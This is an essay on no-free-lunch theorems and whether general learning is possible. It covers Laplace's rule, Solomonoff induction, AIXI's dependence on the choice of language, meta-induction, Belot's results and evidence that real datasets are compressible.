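In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to explain how one method can be more general than another. One of his examples is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads after M heads and N tails. The probability of heads starts at 1/2, rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row, and is about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule suits someone who initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely. Someone who instead considers every sequence of tosses equally likely would still give heads a probability of 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row.

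Yudkowsky compares this rule with a specialist that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. To put numbers on the comparison, suppose a rule loses log₂(1/p) bits on each toss, where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. Always saying 1/2 then costs one bit per toss. The average losses over 1,000 tosses are:

| Source of the tosses | Always 0.5 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
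| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,004 |
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 1,000 | 1,789 | 371 |
| Strict alternation of heads and tails | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |

Laplace's rule comes within 5 bits of the specialist on the specialist's own coin and beats it by more than 1,400 bits on the 7 per cent coin. When there is nothing to learn, its flexibility loses it about 4 bits. Yudkowsky comments that "it may not be a free lunch, but it's not all that expensive". The rule misses the alternation in the last row, though a person would notice it within a dozen tosses and lose very little after that.

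He therefore ranks the specialist, Laplace's rule, a human being and Solomonoff induction in order of increasing generality. Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern that a program much shorter than the data can produce, although nobody can run it exactly. Byrnes notes that on some sequences it does worse than chance forever. A commenter on his post explains that one can construct such a sequence by always choosing the digit to which the method assigns the lower probability. The extra loss from generality can still be small, because Solomonoff induction gives some fixed weight to the hypothesis of a fair coin. Its total loss can therefore exceed that of always assigning probability 1/2 by only a fixed number of bits. On the constructed sequence it gets every digit wrong, but its confidence falls towards 50 per cent.

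Yudkowsky also applies the coin example to Chollet's octopus. He suggests that the part of the brain that controls movement may resemble the specialist, which can never learn, or Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. The latter also starts at 0.73, but it falls to 0.13 after 1,000 tosses of the 7 per cent coin and to about 0.08 after 10,000. The octopus example is consistent with both possibilities. Yudkowsky adds that people at a console could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot, as they learned to drive cars and fly planes.

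He explains our success on the Moon in the same way. The Moon has no air, but electrons have the same charge there as on Earth, so past experience is still useful. He concedes that people would fail in a universe whose future had no compact relation to its past.

His ranking still depends on a task distribution, since the specialist beats Laplace's rule on its own coin. He has in mind the environments "that the real world is liable to generate", but he doesn't describe them further.

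### Three meanings of low entropy

Yudkowsky and the Arbital article both call our universe "low-entropy". The phrase can mean three things. In thermodynamics, a system has low entropy if few microscopic arrangements of its parts would look the same from outside. In Shannon's sense, low entropy means outcomes are predictable. People also use the phrase loosely for things that have a short description, or low Kolmogorov complexity.

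A box of gas shows how much these senses can differ. A litre of helium at room temperature contains about 2.4 × 10²² atoms. Left undisturbed, it settles into the state of highest thermodynamic entropy for its energy and volume, so in the first sense it is as disordered as it can be. Yet its bulk behaviour is extremely predictable. A one-line formula relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Its pressure rises in proportion to its absolute temperature, and the share of its atoms in the left half of the box stays within one part in ten billion of a half. But specifying the position and motion of every atom, as finely as quantum mechanics allows, takes about 22 bits per atom, or 5 × 10²³ bits in all. Almost none of the possible arrangements has a much shorter description.

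A printed book of a million coin tosses is the reverse. Its paper and ink are physically far more orderly than the smoke and ash they would become in a fire, but the tosses are unpredictable and incompressible.

Data can also look unpredictable despite having a short description, as the digits of π do. If a program starts a simulated gas on a neat grid and mixes it by fixed rules, the atoms end up looking randomly placed, but the grid, the rules and the number of steps describe their positions exactly.

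These distinctions expose a flaw in the Arbital article's picture. Placing atoms at random in a box produces a gas, and anyone can learn to predict a gas's pressure. In the world of the theorems, measuring the pressure at 300 and 301 kelvin would not help you predict the pressure at 302. The even average removes every relation between the answers to different questions. Within the same universe, whether such relations exist depends on which questions people ask. Predicting the pressure of the helium is easy, but guessing which half of the box each atom is in, without looking, is hopeless.

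*The Telephone Theorem*, a LessWrong essay, suggests why people might mostly face easier questions. It compares the world to the game of telephone, in which children whisper a message down a line, and argues that information is completely lost unless every step conserves it perfectly. An isolated gas conserves its total energy but loses any usable record of where each atom started. Much of the incompressible detail may therefore never reach anyone far away.

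The argument from an ordered world thus works only if the answers to the questions people care about are related in ways a learner can find. This premise is narrower than "our universe has low entropy". Low entropy matters for a separate reason, because brains and computers need a source of usable energy to run.

### What the human brain proves

The Arbital article's second argument, which doesn't depend on entropy, is that human intelligence works in the real world, so no theorem can rule out a physical system that works at least that well. If a no-free-lunch theorem ruled out machine intelligence in general, the same reasoning would rule out the brain.

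If the brain is a physical system, this argument is sound and shows that human-level ability on the tasks humans do is possible. Few people in this debate deny that. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, cited the theorem in a podcast interview to argue that no machine can be good at literally everything. But he also called humans "a proof of concept" for their own level of generality, as Byrnes quotes him in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). Chollet and LeCun object mostly to the word "general". Byrnes, like Hassabis, replies that it does not mean "universal". He uses it as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which allows exceptions, unlike a general proof.

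Yudkowsky extends the argument to superhuman intelligence. He says that anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence should explain why their reasoning doesn't also show that humans can't far outperform chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been wrong to infer that no human could walk on the Moon. The comparison shows that we can't infer a general limit from the best human performance, but we can't use it to estimate how far above us the limit is.

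Some writers take the brain as evidence for much more. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, another LessWrong essay, observes that people have mastered systems with very different rules, from subatomic particles to narrative. It concludes that "human cognition is universally capable", with pen and paper for whatever doesn't fit in the head. I don't think the examples support this, because they are all systems with enough pattern for people to master. Pen and paper would not help with the helium, since writing down the state of its atoms at a billion bits per second would take about 17 million years. The essay calls such limits merely quantitative, but they can still make a task impossible.

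### DragonGod's objection

The brain also doesn't show that a single method can handle all real tasks. DragonGod, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, develops this point in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* (2022). General intelligence would be compact if one efficient method, not assembled from narrower ones, could solve real-world problems. Otherwise it would be an ensemble, meaning a set of narrow methods and a procedure for choosing, creating and combining them.

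DragonGod agrees that the world is ordered but says that order comes in degrees. In a very orderly world, one compact method might do nearly everything. In a less orderly one, general ability would look more like an ensemble of methods, and DragonGod thinks the human brain is like this. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition leaves people able to recognise faces but not objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but nine-month-olds are better with human faces. People who practise chess or the piano may develop dedicated circuits for those skills. DragonGod infers that the theorems may still constrain us to some extent. If so, a system that became better at prediction in one field would not reliably improve in others, and AI would advance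 more slowly.

DragonGod calls the essay exploratory and gives evidence against its thesis. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests a flexible way of learning. Evolution may also have become stuck with an ensemble even though a compact method was available.

The inference from an ensemble brain to a weakly ordered world is also doubtful because a world can contain a lot of structure and still require many methods. A commenter compares two landscapes where the aim is to find high ground. One is a single broad hill covered in random bumps, and the other is a plain with a hundred tall, thin spikes. The hill's bumps leave little to exploit, but the best method is simple because it only has to model the hill's overall shape. The plain offers much more to gain, but a searcher has to locate each spike separately.

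Another reply in the comments was that a mind that relies on special-purpose methods may be able to make new ones when it needs them, and that anything that improves this ability will help it in many fields. DragonGod answered that the ensemble hypothesis already included such minds. On this view, improving this ability lets a system learn new fields faster without making it more accurate in all the fields it already knows. This disagreement is smaller than the one the essay began with.

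tailcalled gives a reason to expect general ability even if no compact method exists, which is that real problems share subtasks. Someone who collects enough tricks for common subtasks will be able to handle many problems, including new ones. For example, one design of neural network is useful for many kinds of images because of the way light interacts with the world. When a commenter raised the game of Go and the factoring of large numbers as tasks with nothing in common, tailcalled agreed that the algorithms for them are basically distinct, although both benefit from more computing power. Shared subtasks therefore support broad ability without guaranteeing that every pair of tasks has much in common.

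Byrnes's answer to Richards works even if DragonGod is right about the brain. Richards doubted that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, develop new materials and chat about your grandmother's latest visit. Byrnes asks whether one system could build a system for each of these jobs. He imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann the relevant literature, a computer cluster and thirty years to work on protein folding, then giving a second young von Neumann the same time to design a robot traffic guard. Although folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, working out a solution and then building it is similar work in both cases.

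I find this the most convincing reply, because it makes general ability compatible with any number of narrow methods. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, also on LessWrong, adds that someone with a large enough budget could combine existing specialised programs into one system. But as a commenter there points out, no system can store ready-made answers for every possible game. It would have to work out new ones, and its usefulness would depend on how long that took. An AI that needed thirty years to learn each new subject would be general in Byrnes's sense, but of little help with a problem that had to be solved this year.

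## The view that a preference for simplicity needs its own justification

People who call the real world a special case say it is orderly, so a learner that prefers simple patterns will do well in it. Critics reply that this claim is itself a generalisation from experience, and so is open to Hume's objection to induction. The claim also does not define "simple", and different definitions favour different predictions.

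### Two rules that fit the same data

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the problem with arithmetic modulo 19, in which the numbers run from 0 to 18 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. An unknown function f maps each of these numbers to a number in the same range. Someone observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

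About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these observations, and one nineteenth of them give f(0) any particular value. Most people would still answer 0, because the rule f(x) = x fits. But the rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits as well, since the product is zero at all three observed inputs. Modulo 19, this expands to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which gives f(0) = 9.

A statistician might prefer f(x) = x because it belongs to a small set, and a rule from a small set is less likely to fit the data by luck. There are 19² = 361 functions of the form ax + b and 19⁴ = 130,321 of the form ax³ + bx² + cx + d. But the cubic rule also belongs to a set of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Exactly one function in each set of 361 fits the data.

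The set of cubics looks rigged because Ebtekar and colleagues chose its leading terms after seeing the data. They answer that the cubics and the straight lines are formally symmetrical unless we already prefer one set. If the true function is f(x) = x, the straight lines do well and the cubics badly, and if it is the cubic, the reverse happens. The standard measures of a set's flexibility are also the same for both, because adding one fixed function, here x³ − 4x², to every member of a set doesn't change them. A general preference for low powers of x would not help with some other functions that most people would call simple, such as one that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and equals 10 for larger inputs.

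### Why past success does not settle the matter

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to the obvious defence of preferring straight lines, which is that they have worked before. They give every possible function a number. A series of past problems can then be treated as a single function that maps each problem's place in the series to the number of the function that was its correct answer. Guessing what the next problem will be like means guessing an unobserved value of that single function, so the original theorem applies.

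For example, a problem with two yes/no questions has four possible answers: yes-yes, no-no, yes-no and no-yes. Three such problems have 4³ = 64 possible series of answers. If the answer to each of the first two problems is yes-yes, four of the 64 series remain, one for each possible answer to the third. The uniform answers, yes-yes and no-no, are correct in two of those four, the same share as before anyone saw the earlier problems. The share would be the same after any number of earlier problems.

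Evolution also needs a prior bias to produce creatures that generalise to new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each carry a fixed function and survive a day only if it gives the right answer, f(x) = x, for that day's input. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor fits the data. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen will get through a fourth day with a new input, because selection has removed the functions that failed without favouring any of those that passed. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that in real evolution, molecules form simple computing machines more often than complicated ones, so the population had a bias before selection began.

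Goldblum and colleagues argue that machine learning works because real datasets and neural networks share a low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but they raise the same objection by asking "low complexity relative to what, and why". The proof shows only that experience cannot justify a bias for someone who starts with none. Someone who starts with even a slight preference for orderly series of problems can reasonably strengthen it after seeing many orderly problems.

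### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to let every possible program compete. The task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, by stating a probability for the next digit. As in the coin examples, a predictor that gave probability p to the actual digit loses log₂(1/p) bits. Multiplying a predictor's probabilities along a sequence x gives the probability νᵢ(x) that it assigned to the whole sequence. Solomonoff's method takes a weighted sum over all predictors:

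ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x)

The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to at most 1. A predictor whose program is ℓ bits long has weight 2⁻ℓ. As digits arrive, each predictor's share of the total grows or shrinks according to the probability it gave those digits.

This sum comes with a guarantee about regret, which is how much more it loses than some rival. None of its terms is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term, and ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking logarithms, and writing L for total loss, gives

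L(ξ, x) − L(νᵢ, x) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ) = ℓ

A rival with a 500-bit program can therefore beat the mixture by at most 500 bits in total, however long the sequence is and wherever it comes from.

For example, suppose a mixture combines two predictors. One treats every digit as a fair coin flip and has a weight of 3/4. The other always gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and has a weight of 1/4. After ten 1s in a row, the coin-flip predictor has lost 10 bits, the other predictor 1.52 and the mixture 3.51. The mixture has lost 1.99 bits more than the better predictor, and the difference can never exceed log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

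*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that if a computable process, even one involving chance, generates the digits, the mixture's probabilities almost certainly approach the true ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the method as a gold standard for inductive reasoning.

### Simple in which language?

The main objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language can change the length by only a limited amount, but that amount may be large compared with the data. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the cubic above, while f(x) = x takes a page. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any probability distribution amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, because a code can always give the shortest names to the most likely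 objects. The advice to prefer simple hypotheses therefore rules out nothing until someone chooses a language.

The choice of programming language does limited harm to pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that on any computable sequence, the number of wrong guesses is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so a change of language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. This bound may be of little use in the short run, because if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than 1,000 bits, the bound allows a mistake on every one of the first 1,000 digits.

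The choice of language matters far more for an agent whose actions affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a mixture like Solomonoff's to predict the results of its actions and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, they describe a world that seems ordinary as long as the agent behaves that way but never gives any reward again once it does anything else. In a suitably chosen language, this world has a short description and so a large weight in the mixture.

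AIXI will then conform for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from conforming. It never gets evidence of its mistake, because while it conforms, its observations are exactly those it would make in a normal world. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted digit, such a language can lock AIXI into a strategy that is right one time in three, which is worse than tossing a coin. This cannot happen if the agent maximizes only its next reward, because a threat about the future then has no effect.

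It is hard to exclude such languages by rule. One could require that ordinary programs remain almost as short after translation into the new language, but if the tiny reward is one thousandth of the maximum, translation adds only ten bits, so the language would pass. One could also require a short translation in the opposite direction, but both tests compare the new language with a reference language, which somebody has to choose. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural choice from how easily computers simulate one another, and that the procedure gives no answer.

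Their result also undermines Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight. Any computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum in some language, and AIXI scores close to the minimum in others.

### A predictor that nobody can run

Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that any method with the same guarantee must be uncomputable too. In Sterkenburg's version, we take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it as described earlier, always choosing a digit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit. But the procedure for building the sequence is a program, and a rival that follows it predicts every digit perfectly. Therefore, no computable predictor can keep its regret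 bounded against all computable rivals.

A computer can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities, and the approximations converge to the true values if it runs forever, but nobody can calculate how close they are at any given point. Sterkenburg notes that users must eventually stop and make a prediction. If they decide when to stop by a computable rule, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

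Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two common defenses of Solomonoff prediction are incompatible. Defenders say that the choice of language hardly matters because predictors based on different languages agree in the long run. When critics object that nobody can compute these predictors, defenders point to computable approximations. But different computable approximations do not always converge, so defenders who rely on them cannot also appeal to long-run agreement to dismiss the choice of language.

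Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. The proof of the regret bound assumed only that every rival has a positive weight. It would still work, with different numbers, if one 500-bit program had a weight of 1/4 and the remaining weight were spread thinly over all the others. Weights must shrink eventually, because infinitely many of them add up to no more than 1, but the shrinking can start at programs of any length. The guarantee is therefore a reason to include every rival, and Sterkenburg sees no further role in it for simplicity.

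### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no language is simplest in an absolute sense, and propose a bias towards accessible information. Information is accessible if a short instruction is enough to retrieve it, given everything the learner can already draw on, which they call the learner's "information vantage point". The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a one-line command can fetch it on a computer with an internet connection, and the title is enough for someone who knows the play by heart.

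This breaks the symmetry between the two rules modulo 19. An ordinary short program could settle on f(x) = x after a single observation, f(4) = 4. A program could pick out the cubic that early only if it already contained information equivalent to the later observations.

In the formal version, a string q holds the learner's existing information, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. M^q(x) is the probability that a computer with access to q, running a program of random digits, produces an output that begins with x. This is Solomonoff's mixture, except that programs can also read q. The choice of language then matters less, because a program in any language whose interpreter is in q needs only a short pointer to that interpreter.

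The main theorem compares this mixture with any rival predictor. If p is the rival's code, μₚ its predictions and c a constant that does not depend on p, q or x, then

L(M^q, x) − L(μₚ, x) ≤ I(p : x) + c

Here I(p : x) is the number of bits by which the mixture's loss on x would fall if it were given p as well as q. A mixture given p can run it, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. Without p, the mixture's loss therefore exceeds the rival's by at most I(p : x) plus that constant. So a rival can do much better than the mixture only if its code contains information about the data that is missing from q.

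Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips and the rival's code happens to contain the first 300. The rival loses 700 bits and the mixture loses about 1,000, because the mixture has to predict the 300 flips that the rival already has. If the rival's code instead contained a million random digits unrelated to the data, the older bound, which depends only on the code's length, would allow the rival to win by up to a million bits, while the new bound would allow almost no advantage.

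Another theorem addresses whether an engineer could invent a better predictor than the mixture. If a program r bits long writes the rival predictor's code, using q and any number of random digits, the code will contain on average at most about r bits of extra information about the data. We therefore cannot expect a short program to produce a predictor that beats the mixture by much. To apply this to human engineers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that all physical processes, including those in an engineer's brain, are computable.

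### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions. On fair coin flips the mixture does about as badly as guessing, though no accessible rival does better. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that "we cannot be sure that the world adheres to any structure". They ask whether a learner could have done better with the information it had, instead of whether the future will resemble the past.

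The theorem also doesn't determine what to predict. Suppose a learner has seen a million 0s. If it treats them as the start of the sequence it is predicting, it gives a 1 almost no chance of coming next. If it treats them as background information and starts a new sequence, the chance it gives a 1 stays above a fixed level, however many 0s it has seen. Both procedures satisfy the theorem, which limits their losses on different stretches of data.

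The constant can also matter when data are scarce. Picking one cubic out of 130,321 takes only 17 bits, and a blind guess at f(0) takes about 4. A guarantee with even a few bits of slack therefore cannot establish that 0 is a better answer than 9. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a suitable reference computer keeps the constants small. Their result is more useful for long sequences, where a fixed number of bits matters little.

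The guarantee also depends on how we score predictions. It fails if we simply count mistakes, because Putnam's construction then produces a sequence on which every guess is wrong. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, although neither rule contains any special information. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such sequences unnatural, since building one against their mixture requires the mixture's incomputable probabilities. They suspect, but have not proved, that a modified bound would cover other scores.

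Like Solomonoff's original, the mixture is incomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues present it as an ideal that practical systems might approximate. Whether neural networks approximate it is an empirical question.

### Following the best record

The emphasis on accessible methods comes from Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf. He defends meta-induction, which means relying on the accessible prediction methods that have done best so far. In a 2019 book he presented this as a solution to Hume's problem.

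Copying whichever forecaster has the best record so far can go badly. Suppose Bob is right on odd days and Ann is right on even days. Someone who copies the leader, and chooses Ann when they are level, follows Ann on the first day and is wrong. Bob now leads, so the copier follows him on the second day and is wrong again. The forecasters are then level and the cycle repeats, so the copier is always wrong although each forecaster is right half the time. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, instead uses a weighted average that favours methods with better records. In the long run, this average does at least as well as the best accessible method on every sequence, though it lags slightly early on.

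Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts guarantees of this kind and explains why they don't contradict his theorems. The theorems compare the methods' average scores, not their scores on each problem. In the earlier search example, algorithm A needed 3, 2 and 1 checks on the three functions with a single 1, while B needed 2, 1 and 3. Both average 2, but A is never more than one check behind B, whereas B is two checks behind A on one function, so someone who wants to limit the worst shortfall has a reason to choose A.

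Wolpert thinks such guarantees are weak when applied to scientists, who compare only a few theories at a time and do not switch after every observation. His point about anti-cross-validation also applies here, since as many priors favour following the method with the worst record as the one with the best. Schurz agrees, but answers that a person who can see the predictions of such a contrarian method can add it to the pool. Meta-induction will then come to match the contrarian in worlds where the contrarian does best.

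Wolpert and Schurz also disagree about whether the theorems depend on weighting all worlds equally. Wolpert says they do not, since all methods still perform equally well when we average over every possible prior. Schurz replies that this average also weights all worlds equally, only indirectly. He is right, but his example doesn't show it. He averages over every possible bias of a coin and finds that the next toss has a 1/2 probability of heads. That is true only of the first toss, because after four heads the same average gives a 5/6 probability of another head, as Laplace's rule does.

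The reply works if we average over all ways of assigning probabilities to whole sequences. Two tosses have four possible results, and averaging evenly over all such assignments gives each result a probability of 1/4, so the first toss carries no information about the second.

Schurz's main argument is that equal weighting gives a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods, although there are uncountably many of them. Intelligent prediction can succeed only on those sequences, so he thinks nobody should exclude them in advance. This is a good reason to try learning from experience, but not to expect success, because the method with the best record in a poor pool may still be a poor method.

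### Failure without any averaging

The results in Belot (2020), *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, use no weighting, so Schurz's complaint about equal weighting does not apply to them. The learner again predicts an endless sequence, here of 0s and 1s. In the strictest version, it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Every learner then fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. If a learner makes no mistakes after the first n digits, those digits and its own rule determine the rest of the sequence. It can therefore succeed on at most one sequence for each finite string of opening digits. This means the sequences it succeeds on can be put in a numbered list, but there are too many infinite sequences to list them all.

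Belot also considers a weaker standard, under which mistakes may continue as long as their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. Each learner now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form a meagre set. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. To keep the sequence out of the set of sequences on which a learner succeeds, the second player can follow any n digits with n more that all contradict the learner's guesses. At least half of all guesses so far are then wrong, and since the player can do this on every turn, the share of mistakes does not shrink to zero.

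A similar result holds when both the learner and the sequence must be computable. So assuming that the world follows computable laws is not enough to make success typical in Belot's sense.

However, a meagre set can be very probable. If we toss a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1. Yet the second player could prevent this by adding longer and longer runs of heads, so the sequences in which the share settles at one half also form a meagre set. Belot's theorems show that no method handles most conceivable sequences, but they do not show how likely a learner is to meet a sequence on which it fails.

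### Bias as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald question whether learning needs a general principle that the world is suited to induction, an assumption that most of this debate shares with Hume. In their view, the no-free-lunch theorems concern algorithms that take only data. When the user also supplies a set of candidate rules, called a model, we can reasonably ask only that the algorithm do as well as possible with that model.

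A common method is to choose whichever rule in the model makes the fewest errors on the data. In the example modulo 19, this method returns f(x) = x if the model consists of the straight lines, and the cubic if it consists of the 361 cubics. The method works correctly in both cases, so if the result is wrong, whoever chose the model is responsible.

On this view, cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation. Suppose one rule is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and another on 30 per cent, and we test both on 1,000 examples that neither has seen. If the examples are independent and come from the same source as future cases, the chance that the worse rule makes no more errors than the better one is less than one in 400 million. Cross-validation will therefore almost certainly keep the better rule, and anti-cross-validation the worse one. This difference doesn't show up in Wolpert's average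 because, on almost all the targets it includes, both rules are wrong about half the time and choosing between them gains nothing.

The argument still assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, which Hume would have questioned. But a doctor or an engineer can often use knowledge of the subject to support both that assumption and the choice of model, without a principle about the universe as a whole. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a harder case, an AI system that has to answer questions on almost any subject. Nobody chooses a separate model for each question, so the system needs one bias that suits a great many tasks. Whether a single bias can do that depends on what those tasks have in common.

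## What structure real-world problems share

One learner can do well on many problems only if those problems have something in common. They might share only compressibility, meaning that each has its own short description. Or they might contain some of the same patterns, so that work on one helps with the next. The evidence is much better for compressibility than for shared patterns.

### From classifier to compressor

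Goldblum and colleagues measure how compressible a dataset's labels are by training a classifier on it. The classifier gives each possible label a probability, and arithmetic coding, a standard technique, stores the true label in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave that label. For example, if a classifier for a yes/no question gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 and is right nine times in ten, each label it gets right takes 0.15 bits and each one it gets wrong takes 3.32, for an average of 0.47 bits per label instead of 1.

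The classifier's own description also counts towards the total, so the shortest description of the labels, given the inputs, is at most the cost of coding them with the classifier, plus the length of the classifier, plus a small overhead. Divided by the number of examples n, this becomes

K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n

K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier p, and K(Y|X) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels Y when the program can read the inputs X. CE is the cross-entropy, the classifier's average loss per label, measured using natural logarithms. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. The term 2 log₂ K(p) covers the bits needed to mark where the classifier's description ends, and c depends only on the programming language.

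If the classifier above takes 20,000 bits to describe, the scheme needs about 24,700 bits for 10,000 examples, while a plain list of labels needs only 10,000. The scheme needs about 67,000 bits for 100,000 examples and about 489,000 for a million, both fewer than a plain list needs. A classifier of fixed size that keeps beating chance will always compress the labels once there are enough examples.

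The no-free-lunch theorem of Goldblum and colleagues, under which no small classifier can predict random labels, follows from this inequality. In its exact form, if n labels come at random from C equally likely classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2/n)(K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

Assigning every class the same probability gives a loss of ln C, so the subtracted term is the most that a classifier can improve on uniform guessing. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, uniform guessing gives a loss of 3.32 bits per label. Ignoring c, the chance that any classifier with a 16,000-bit (2-kilobyte) description gets below 3.00 bits per label is less than one in a million. This limit covers all such classifiers at once, including any that someone picks after seeing the labels.

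### How far real datasets compress

Goldblum and colleagues tried this on tables from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. They first discarded rows until every class had the same number of examples, so that a network couldn't save bits by favoring the most common class. They let each network's weights vary in only 250 to 2,000 independent directions, which kept its description short. For most of the tables, the network and the coded labels together took up much less space than a plain list of the labels.

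The labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes, also compressed well. A plain list of labels for the 50,000 training photographs takes 20.8 kilobytes for CIFAR-10 and 41.5 for CIFAR-100. The code for the network and the decompressor takes about 2.5 kilobytes, which leaves plenty of room for the weights and the corrections.

They also compressed whole datasets, without any labels, using the ordinary program bzip2. A set of Amazon reviews compressed to 393.2 megabytes and a set of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the decompression program. After random shuffling, the same data compressed to only 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. The original order therefore made the compressed reviews 53 per cent smaller and the compressed speech 14 per cent smaller, and a better compressor might save more.

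Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a bias built for one field works in another by turning tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, into pictures with one pixel for each feature. They gave these to convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs and detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relation to each other, yet the networks predicted well, which Goldblum and colleagues attribute to a general preference for simple functions. The networks' bias towards photographs therefore did not prevent them from learning from the tables, though this doesn't show that the tables and photographs have patterns in common.

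### Who chose the datasets

People publish a dataset when they expect the inputs to help predict the labels, so nobody builds a benchmark for predicting lottery draws from the weather. If the inputs were informative in only one problem out of a hundred, and people published only those problems, every published dataset would still be compressible, just as it would be if all problems were learnable.

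Goldblum and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by limiting their claim to problems people care about. But people also care when the next big earthquake will come. And a problem may be missing from the benchmarks because every method failed on it. A fairer test would use questions that somebody collected before anyone knew whether the inputs would help.

Selection can't fully explain why published datasets are learnable, because people can select only from what exists. If the labels of every candidate dataset were fair coin flips, researchers would almost certainly never have found one that compressed noticeably. The published datasets therefore show that there are many learnable problems, but they provide little evidence about what share of all the problems people care about is learnable.

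Other kinds of structure help besides compressible labels. If some cases come up far more often than others, a learner can benefit from remembering them because it will meet them again. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove that any algorithm that ignores the order of its training examples will have an error on new cases close to its training error once the number of examples is large compared with the exponential of the data's Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. For N equally likely cases, that exponential is N. They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem showing that a learner that can assume nothing else needs about that many examples. The number of possible photographs is far larger than any training set, so a learner that succeeds on photographs must be using relations between different cases.

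### An explanation from physics

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) traces those relations to the laws of physics. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades. A table of the probability that each one shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, yet networks with a few million parameters can recognise cats.

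Their explanation starts from the negative logarithm of the probability of the data, which physicists call the Hamiltonian. In physics this is usually a polynomial of degree 2 to 4, so each term multiplies at most four quantities together. Physical influence is also local (things directly affect only what is next to them), and the laws of physics are symmetrical (they are the same at every place and time).

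Suppose a microphone takes 1,000 readings of air pressure. A general polynomial of degree 2 in these readings has 501,501 coefficients. If each reading interacts only with its neighbours, 3,000 coefficients remain. (Lin and colleagues give 2n for n readings, which seems to leave out one term per reading.) If the same rule also holds throughout the recording, only three coefficients remain, plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

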